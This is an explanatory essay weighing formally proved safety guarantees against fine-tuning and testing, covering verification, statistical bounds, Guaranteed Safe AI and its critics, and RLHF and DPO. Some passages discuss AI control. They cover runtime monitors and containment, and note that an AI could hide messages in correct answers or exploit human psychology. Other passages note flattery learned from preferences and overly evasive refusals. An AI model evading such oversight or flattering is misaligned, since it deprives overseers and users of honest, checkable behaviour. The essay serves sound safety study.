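# Provable guarantees versus expressive power in AI safety interventions

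## What a guarantee promises and what expressive power means

People who work on AI safety have two broad kinds of tool. Some come with a mathematical proof of one narrow property, such as that small changes to an image will not flip a classifier's answer, or that a program will not crash on certain inputs. Others, mainly further training, change how a model behaves across almost everything it does, but the developer has only test results as evidence, not a proof. Choosing between them usually means trading the strength of a guarantee against expressive power, and both terms need defining.

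### The three parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a specific property holds for every case in a specified class, under stated assumptions. "This program is safe" is not a guarantee because it doesn't specify the property, the class of cases, or the assumptions.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem finished work that illustrates all three. They used Anthropic's model Claude to prove facts about 239 entry points (places where automated testing tools feed data into a program) in 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed internal check. The cases are inputs under 64 megabytes. The main assumption is that the real machine behaves like the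 proofs' mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs therefore don't cover a 65-megabyte file, or whether a library that exits normally gives the right answer.

Proofs about neural networks have the same structure. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses a precondition φ to describe the allowed inputs and a postcondition ψ to describe the safe outputs. The task is to prove f(φ) ⊆ ψ, which means that every output the network f can give on an allowed input is safe. Here ψ is the property and φ is the class of cases. The proof also implicitly assumes that f, a mathematical function, accurately represents the program running on a chip.

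Assumptions are the easiest part of a guarantee to overlook. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its C code meets its specification, and its developers list their assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the hardware works as modeled and that, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct. About 1,200 lines of startup code fall outside the proof. The developers also list an assumption they know to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the model leaves out timing. The developers see the list as a strength because reviewers can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. That seems right, though some assumptions about the physical world always remain.

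For AI systems that act in the world, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases safety guarantees on three components. A safety specification states the property to be proved, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier produces a guarantee that holds relative to the world model. The paper includes a world model because most harms are outcomes, and without one a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. For example, someone could prove that a chatbot never prints a certain phrase, but whether its advice injures the reader also depends on facts about the reader. The specification gap is the difference between the property proved and the harm people want to prevent.

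### A perfect guarantee that is worth nothing

A handwritten-digit classifier that answers "seven" for every image is perfectly robust, because no alteration of any size can change its answer. It is also wrong about nine times in ten. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) includes the general point that robustness is trivial to achieve without requiring accuracy.

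*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) contains a proof that a classifier on real-valued inputs cannot be robust at every input if it ever gives two different answers. If you move gradually from an input with one answer to an input with another, the answer must change somewhere along the way, and at that point an arbitrarily small change to the input can change the answer. Only a constant classifier, like the "seven" program, avoids this. Practical certificates therefore apply to particular inputs, and researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which a model's answer is correct and provably stable. The "seven" program would have a certified accuracy of about 10%.

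Ordinary software proofs can also be empty, even when a proof checker accepts them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a theorem can be "true and useless", for instance because it assumes conditions that nothing satisfies.

### Two meanings of expressive power

The "seven" program lacks expressive power, the range of functions or behaviors that a system can still produce once an intervention is in place. The program can compute only one function. Interventions reduce this range by very different amounts. A rule that blocks certain tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text) makes some outputs impossible. Fine-tuning mostly changes how likely each output is, and the model can usually still produce any text it could before.

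Logicians use "expressive power" differently, to mean how much a specification language can state. An engineer can use simple inequalities to state that a label stays fixed within some distance of an image. Stating that a robot must never enter a room until the person inside has left requires a language with words for "never" and "until", such as a temporal logic. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety specifications can include such properties, as well as questions about what would have happened otherwise, and that reward functions (the numerical scores used to train many AI systems) typically cannot express them. However, their specifications exclude scores with no upper bound, because a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely and then stop optimizing.

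Confusing the expressive power of a specification language with that of the system it describes leads to bad arguments in both directions. An engineer can write a specification for the "seven" program in the richest logic available, and the program will still answer "seven". Someone can also take a large language model, about as flexible a system as exists, and prove only that its output is in a valid data format. A richer specification language lets people state properties closer to the harm they care about, though the proofs are usually harder, and it doesn't restrict the system. When people worry that a guarantee reduces expressive power, they mean that the system will be able to do less.

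### Five techniques compared

The five techniques below run from proofs about a model's internals to training with no proof at all.

| Technique | What it changes | What it proves | For which cases | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | A model's internal vectors, to remove a chosen attribute such as gender. | No linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess. | All linear predictors, on data like the data behind the edit. | Whether nonlinear predictors, including the rest of the model, can recover the attribute. |
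| Certified robustness | How a classifier learns, or how it turns an input into an answer. | The answer stays the same. Some methods allow a small chance of error. | Every change to a given input up to a stated size. | Larger or different changes, and inputs without a certificate. |
| Constrained decoding | Text generation, by blocking every token that would break a formal rule. | The finished text obeys the rule. | Every finished output, whatever the prompt. | Whether the text is true, useful or harmless. |
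| Formal verification | Often nothing. Sometimes engineers redesign a system to make the proof possible. | The system meets its specification. | Every input and situation that the specification includes. | Whether the specification matches what people want, and whether the assumptions hold. |
| Behavioral fine-tuning | The model's weights, through training that favors wanted behavior. | Nothing. | None. Tests cover only what the testers try. | Behavior in all other situations. |

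The cases a guarantee covers can be predictors rather than inputs. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method of concept erasure, proves linear guardedness, meaning that no linear predictor someone might train on the edited vectors beats a constant guess. The proof covers only those predictors, not everything the model might do with the vectors.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system has a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. For safety properties, this means a sound verifier never declares an unsafe system safe, and a complete one can confirm every safe system.

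Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete. A more realistic complete verifier searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none. It is complete because a safe system has no counterexamples to find, but it may miss a real failure in an unsafe one.

Verification that is both sound and complete takes a lot of computation. Exact methods turn the network into a large logical or optimization problem, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the number of combinations they must examine tends to grow explosively. A faster alternative computes an outer bound, a simpler set that contains every output the network could give. If the whole set is safe, so is the network. If part of the set is unsafe, the verifier has to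 return "unknown", because the network may never reach that part. This method gives up completeness but keeps soundness, which is normally the better choice for safety.

Even a sound verifier's guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of the network. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while deployed networks round their numbers. In one common number format, with rounding downward, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Chips that run many operations in parallel may not keep to a fixed order. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested failed on networks built to exploit such differences.

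The verifier can also have bugs, which can make a certificate false even when the mathematics behind it is sound. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) documents a certifier that reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and provably stable. The researchers then found allowed changes that flipped the answer for 8,682 of the images it had called stable.

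### Proofs, statistical bounds and test results

A worst-case proof covers every case in its class, including whichever one an attacker would pick. A statistical bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence, for cases drawn from a particular source. A test result records what happened on the inputs that someone tried. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes a proof from a test result by what would refute it. One counterexample within the certified range refutes a certificate, but it doesn't refute a report of 90% accuracy under attack, because that report already allows for failures.

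As an example of a statistical guarantee, suppose testers run 10,000 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. This confidence level describes the method, because if the rate were 0.03% or more, the tests would show no failures at most about one time in twenty. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at about 3/n when n tests show no failures.

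This is real evidence, and for common failures it takes relatively few tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a system with a 1% harm rate below 5%. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more. A rate just under 0.03% still allows nearly 300 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests a day, and bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million clean tests. Kaur also finds that a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds by a factor of two between a harm rate and one half as large if the larger rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

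This arithmetic is valid only if the tests are independent and their inputs are drawn in the same way as the inputs the system will meet in use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million safe miles, but human drivers then get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The old bound no longer applies, even though the car has not changed. The bound also does not apply when a user is deliberately looking for a failure, or when a model can tell that someone is testing it.

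Even when the inputs do match, a bound computed from samples is correct only up to a confidence level that the tester chooses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as a major limitation of one standard method. Better statistics do not remove the need for matching inputs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tries to bound a harder quantity, the probability that the next case will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed pool of 4,961. They could check their bound exactly because they knew the whole pool, but a developer about to release a model does not have the pool of future users.

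### Three positions

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some threshold of risk, developers should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, and that testing alone cannot provide one. Others think developers should train good behavior as broadly as they can and test it thoroughly, because nobody can define most of the harms that matter precisely enough to prove their absence. A third group would prove a few narrow properties where the specification is clear and a failure would be serious, and rely on training and testing for the rest.

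## The case for proving systems safe before they are deployed

Random testing can miss a rare failure that an attacker could find. Suppose that one input in a billion makes an AI system do something catastrophic. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of hitting that input, so the system will almost certainly pass. An attacker who searches deliberately may find it much sooner. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base their case for proof on this difference. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to hack systems as well as the best human hackers do. They conclude that the only way to be sure of controlling it is to run nothing that lacks a machine-checked proof of safety.

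Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, called proof the best technique then available for guaranteeing safety. Tegmark (2023), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, argued that harm from a superintelligent adversary has to be made impossible, because trying to prevent it isn't enough. Tegmark would outlaw AGI without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't legally sell a drug with no figures on its side effects.

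There is good evidence that testing misses vulnerabilities that attackers find. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. But this doesn't show that anyone could have proved ChatGPT safe.

### What a missing proof means

Tegmark and Omohundro also make a more abstract argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable enough adversary may find.

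If a fully described computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists, because someone could in principle check every state, and the completed check would be a proof. But 64 bytes of memory have 2^512 possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the proof may be too long for anyone to find or store. A developer who looks for a proof and fails has therefore learned little about whether the system is safe. When the safety property concerns the outside world, the proof also depends on axioms that describe that world. If no proof exists, then harm occurs in some world that fits the axioms, but that world may not be ours.

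A more modest claim, which doesn't rely on Gödel's work, is that complex software that nobody designed to be provable usually has exploitable flaws. People keep finding them even in basic tools such as the SSH remote-login program.

### Code that carries its own proof

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker written in 300 lines of Python. People could therefore use code from an AI they neither understand nor trust, as long as the AI doesn't also write the checker.

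They would extend this to physical machines. Chips would run only code that came with a proof, and secure hardware would check that a formal rule was met before a drone took off or a DNA synthesizer started work. A terrorist group trying to make a virus would then face a check at every stage, from the AI that designs the molecule to the machine that builds it.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code. In a toy example Tegmark describes, researchers trained a small network to add binary numbers and automatically turned the result into a Python program. They then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data.

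Addition has a short, exact algorithm, but nobody knows whether most of what large networks do has one. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance because they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning, not execution. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, doubts this and predicts in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. If that's right, the proposal would greatly reduce expressive power, since the verified program would do only the part of the network's work that someone managed to rewrite.

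### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, define a broader family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. In these approaches, the AI can remain an opaque neural network because the verifier can check its proposed actions without examining how it chose them.

The formal definition starts with a policy π, the rule the AI uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because designers often don't know the odds. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, such as the probability of driving for an hour without a collision. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Ideally, the public would help decide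 how much risk to permit.

A self-driving car is one of the paper's examples. To see how the parts fit together, suppose the specification is that the car never hits a pedestrian while it is moving. The numbers here are only for illustration. The world model assumes that:

- pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 meters per second;
- the car sees everyone nearby and starts braking within half a second;
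- the brakes reduce its speed by at least 6 meters per second every second.

At 10 meters per second, the car travels 5 meters before it starts braking and 8.3 meters while braking, so it stops within 13.3 meters, after about 2.2 seconds. A pedestrian can cover 6.5 meters in that time. If the nearest person is at least 20 meters away, the car can therefore always stop before reaching them.

A neural network can plan a self-driving car's movements by any method. Before each move, a verifier checks that the car could still stop in time afterwards. If it couldn't, a simple backup controller brakes instead. Nobody has to understand the network or predict what a pedestrian will do.

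The world model could still be wrong, and the paper gives a formula that accounts for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the car takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million, the bound is 99.99% for ten seconds and about 96.5% for an hour's drive, which has 36,000 steps. If the verifier can only show that the chance of a violation within the model is at most δ, the total chance of harm is at most δ + nε.

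The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it. By the rule of three, showing that ε is below one in a million takes about three million independent steps without a model error, under the same conditions in which the system will be used. A guarantee about the physical world therefore depends partly on the kind of sampling that Tegmark and Omohundro set out to avoid. This is the most serious weakness in the position, and it gets worse when an adversary is involved.

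### Levels short of full proof

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No explicit model (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1). | Causal models, often machine-generated, that people test (2) or experts fully audit (3). | Models with a proof that they are faithful to basic physics (4), or no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world (5). |
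| Safety specification (0–7) | None (0), human judges' intuitions (1), or plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets (2). | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), logic with neural networks that recognize human concepts (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5). | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in every context (7). |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee (0), or tests of increasing thoroughness (1–5). | Methods that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7), or that also show how much they have left to cover (8). | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero (9), or one with a proof short enough for people to read (10). |

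*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by co-author Nora Ammann, explains that verifiers at levels 6 and 7 produce estimates that become more trustworthy with more computation. But nobody can rely on such an estimate at any given moment, because the search may have missed a way for the system to fail.

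The levels also bear on the common complaint that advocates mostly promise failure rates of 0%, which Dickson (2024) makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. This is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of AGI that never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons, but less fair to Guaranteed Safe AI, which accepts a proved 1% bound on some failure as a guarantee. Ammann calls the choice between certainty and mere estimates a false dichotomy.

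Still, Dickson is right that limiting the chance of making a dangerous pathogen to 1% is not much of a safeguard. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Bounds are easier to prove than certainty, but against attackers both the bounds and ε have to be tiny.

### When the world differs from the model

On an icy road, the brakes in the example might reduce the car's speed by only 3 meters per second every second. The car would then need 21.7 meters to stop and could hit someone standing still 20 meters away, even though the proof would still be valid.

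Dickson expects every proof about a physical system to have this problem, and gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

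Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that with the three-part design "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Developers now have to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Even some people who are very worried about superintelligence don't ask for proof. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers "No", because any proof about an AI's behavior in the real world could fail if we are wrong about how the world works.

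Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids such assumptions. Writing them down also lets outsiders inspect them, so a regulator can ask whether the braking assumption holds on ice. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and listing assumptions doesn't show that none are missing.

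They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a defender's model has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker's only has to be right about one that does.

The comparison with bridges is more persuasive. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. However, engineers achieved this with approximate models, safety margins and inspections, so the example supports careful modeling more than proof.

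### Overestimating what could happen

Ammann's main reply is that a world model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model can correctly keep a temperature's predicted range below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The car's model similarly allows for every path a pedestrian could take. This largely answers another of Dickson's objections, that proofs about the world would need impossibly detailed data about its starting state. Dickson cites a multi-year Google project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, but a model can rule out a pedestrian running at 100 meters per second without a map of the pedestrian's brain.

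A cautious model of the world, however, can rule out almost everything the AI might do. Stronger assumptions allow the AI to do more, but they can fail in more ways. Under the assumptions above, the car would have to crawl past anyone standing at the curb, because that person might step out. To get a useful car, the designers would have to assume that people at the curb usually stay there, and someone will eventually break that assumption.

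The same thing happens in pure calculation. In a discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* (2024), Omohundro gives the example of computing x − x when x is between 0 and 1. The simplest interval method treats the two x's as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Better methods keep track of how quantities are related. Another commenter objected that for real language models the ranges grow too wide to be useful, and that better methods quickly become too slow.

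Omohundro granted that bounding large networks might not be fruitful, and proposed building systems that people can verify instead. The AI would have to produce a simpler program or control policy for the task, along with a proof that it meets the safety requirements. If the AI can't, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". This avoids Hatfield-Dodds's objection that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify. Hatfield-Dodds also thought that applying such a rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", and Omohundro's answer doesn't resolve this objection.

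### Adversaries and changing physics

So far ε has been an ordinary error rate for accidental hazards such as ice. An adversary, however, can deliberately look for whatever the model leaves out. Omohundro gives the example of mechanical engineers, whose model of how steel beams bend no longer applies if an attacker can interfere with the beams' manufacture. Formal models must therefore also include ways in which their own assumptions could fail. This is sensible, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding possible failures, and a sample of ordinary beams can't give the probability that someone will sabotage the next one.

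AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises an extreme version of the problem, which is that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that current theories are extremely accurate within certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay inside them. Ammann also excludes AI systems that could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Ordinary omissions, like ice or a bad batch of steel, are a much bigger worry.

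For those, both the paper and the response to critics recommend a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the world model predicts and hands control to a backup when they differ. The black-box simplex architecture, as Ammann describes it, works much like the car example. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover for the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. This answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees may last only a short time, since a series of short guarantees can be enough. It doesn't fully answer the ice problem, because the monitor may not detect the ice until the car brakes too slowly, and the backup uses the same brakes.

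Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which can tie a certificate to a particular device. But someone still has to trust or inspect the hardware, as Dickson points out.

### Proving that DNA is harmless

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety", and critics called this the clearest case of overreach. Hatfield-Dodds said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would take a simulation of the whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most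 of them far more complicated.

Ammann replies that showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting the illness. It would be enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This is overestimation again, and it would also block some helpful gene therapies. Ammann admits that doing this is too hard for now.

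The reply undercuts the claim that only a whole-body simulation would be enough, and it narrows the specification gap. But the gap remains, because the reply replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", and the DNA-screening example in Dalrymple and colleagues' own paper also covers toxic substances, which can do harm without infecting anyone.

Omohundro has since described a much simpler plan. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That turns a biology problem into one of software and hardware security, where formal methods have a much better record. The board would still have to judge without proof which sequences are harmless. Scientists also couldn't make a new sequence until the board approved it.

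### People and language

Ammann says the approach works best where the science is solid, as in managing electrical grids or supply chains, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots. Yet the response addresses AI systems so capable that talking to them directly may be unsafe, because they could exploit human psychology. A reader commenting on the response asked how anyone would produce a sound overestimate of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it, and nobody has a good answer.

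The proposal avoids the question by containing the AI. People would see only outputs that the verifier had approved, but an AI could still hide a message in a correct answer. Ammann would therefore require a second proof, that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. The answer may be very useful, but the AI has no freedom in choosing it, so the design trades expressive power for a guarantee.

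Advocates argue that proof is urgent because general-purpose AI is dangerous, and that it's feasible because grids and software are well understood. Both claims can be true, but proving a grid controller safe doesn't make a chatbot safe. Dickson's other main doubt was that AI would mostly help with writing proofs, while the harder work lies in modeling and specification. Machine-written proofs, such as Claude's proofs that programs won't crash, don't resolve this doubt because they concern software rather than the physical world.

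### The unpickable lock

One project Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. It's a small test of provable safety, with a physical object, a clear adversary and a property that people care about. Omohundro would make the proof easier by separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals the key's correct shape. The specification would still need to define picking, and commenters soon asked which unusual tools would count.

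Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would succeed by the end of 2026, and Goldhaber accepted. To win, Goldhaber needs a formally verified design and at least three physical copies. Goldhaber later put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project combining physical and computer security had started in the previous six months.

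## The case for training good behavior and testing it

Hatfield-Dodds bet against the unpickable lock but, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, still calls formal verification an important part of a portfolio. Hatfield-Dodds argues that it can't replace other safety work, because many useful AI systems won't come with a proof. Developers currently use behavioral fine-tuning on those systems and then test the result.

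### Examples, then preferences

A newly trained language model predicts the next token of internet text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made GPT-3 better at doing what users ask.

OpenAI first used supervised learning, training the language model on good answers written by contractors to make similar answers more likely. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to score each answer by how much people would probably like it. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers would score higher.

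Learning from comparisons is an older idea. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. People compared pairs of short clips of behavior, so nobody had to write a formula for good performance.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

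P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of the two answers, exp is the exponential function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits people's choices as well as possible.

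Suppose a user asks whether their first short story is ready to send to a magazine. Answer A praises the dialogue and explains why the ending doesn't work yet, while Answer B calls the story perfect. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is about 1, because σ(1) is about 0.73.

The reinforcement-learning step then maximizes the average of r(x, y), where y is the language model's answer, minus a penalty β × KL(p, q). Here p is the model in training, q is a copy saved before this step (the reference model), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p's answers have drifted from q's. The positive number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

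### Training without a separate reward model

Reinforcement learning on language models is complicated and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid it. They start from the exact solution to the penalized problem:

p\*(y | x) = q(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p\*(y | x) is the probability that the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) is the reference model's probability. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But if you solve this equation for r and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z(x) cancels, because both answers share the same prompt. That leaves a loss, a number for training to reduce, that depends only on the language model and its reference copy:

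loss = −log σ( β log[p(A | x)/q(A | x)] − β log[p(B | x)/q(B | x)] )

A is now the answer the person preferred, p(A | x) is the probability that the model in training gives it, and log is the natural logarithm. Training minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Each term β log(p/q) acts as a score that is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

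In the short-story example, suppose the reference model gives A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2, and β is 0.5. Real answers of several sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. At the start, p equals q, so both terms are zero and the formula predicts that 50% of people will prefer A. If training then raises A to 0.2 and lowers B to 0.1, the terms become 0.35 and −0.35, the gap is 0.69, and the predicted share rises to 67%. That is still below 73%, so training continues until the gap is about 1. By then A is about 3.7 times as likely as B, although it started out half as likely. Reinforcement learning with a reward gap of 1 would reach the same ratio if it worked perfectly.

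### Written principles and documents

Tens of thousands of human preferences are expensive to collect, and nobody can work out what a model will learn from them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harm with about ten written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They had a model answer requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticize its own answer in light of a principle, and rewrite it. After several rounds, they fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI system picked the one in each pair that better fit a principle. They used these choices to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. They could now change the training target by editing a sentence, though they admit choosing the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

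A newer method adds training on documents that describe the intended character, because examples rarely determine what a model should learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with examples in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. A model might learn to favor cheap things, American things, or just certain cheeses. The researchers trained one copy of a small model on documents that attributed such preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American values. Both copies then trained on the same cheese examples. The first came to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

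Anthropic uses a similar method for Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. The training also includes fictional stories about AIs that behave well, with narration that explains the characters' reasons. The researchers suspect that documents teach knowledge better than chats do because a model learns most of its facts from documents.

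### Aiming at qualities nobody can define

Fine-tuning is the most expressive of the five techniques because developers can aim it at anything that people can recognize in examples or describe in words, and the trained model can still produce almost any text. For example, nobody has a formal definition of tact, but the people who compared the two answers about the short story didn't need one. The other four techniques need someone to state precisely what to remove, keep stable, block or prove. By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* gives the company's central aim as "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

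Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, for any pattern of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry formula, some language model represents it through the scores β log(p/q). The theorem establishes that such a model exists, but not that a particular training run will find it.

Early results were impressive. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. On tasks such as summarization, the fine-tuned models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Fine-tuning lowered scores on some standard tests, including translation, but mixing ordinary text into the training recovered most of the loss.

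But training can aim at a quality and miss it. Ouyang and colleagues couldn't measure honesty, because that would mean comparing a model's answers with its beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. They also stopped asking contractors whether answers were "potentially harmful", because judging this took too much speculation. Training has a specification gap too. Its target is what a particular group of people preferred, so if most of them had liked flattery, the same formulas would have trained the model to flatter. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

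Bai and colleagues at Anthropic note that an assistant that always answers "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, like the classifier that always answers "seven". In their earlier work, contractors rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions.

### Why training proves nothing about untested inputs

Proving that a chatbot is honest would first require defining the set of honest outputs. Training is attractive because it doesn't need this definition, but without one, the chatbot's honesty can't be proved.

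Training does not prove that a model has a property, even when the property is easy to define. The loss is an average over the comparisons that people collected, so a low loss is compatible with any behavior on a prompt outside that collection. A separate verifier might still prove something about the finished model.

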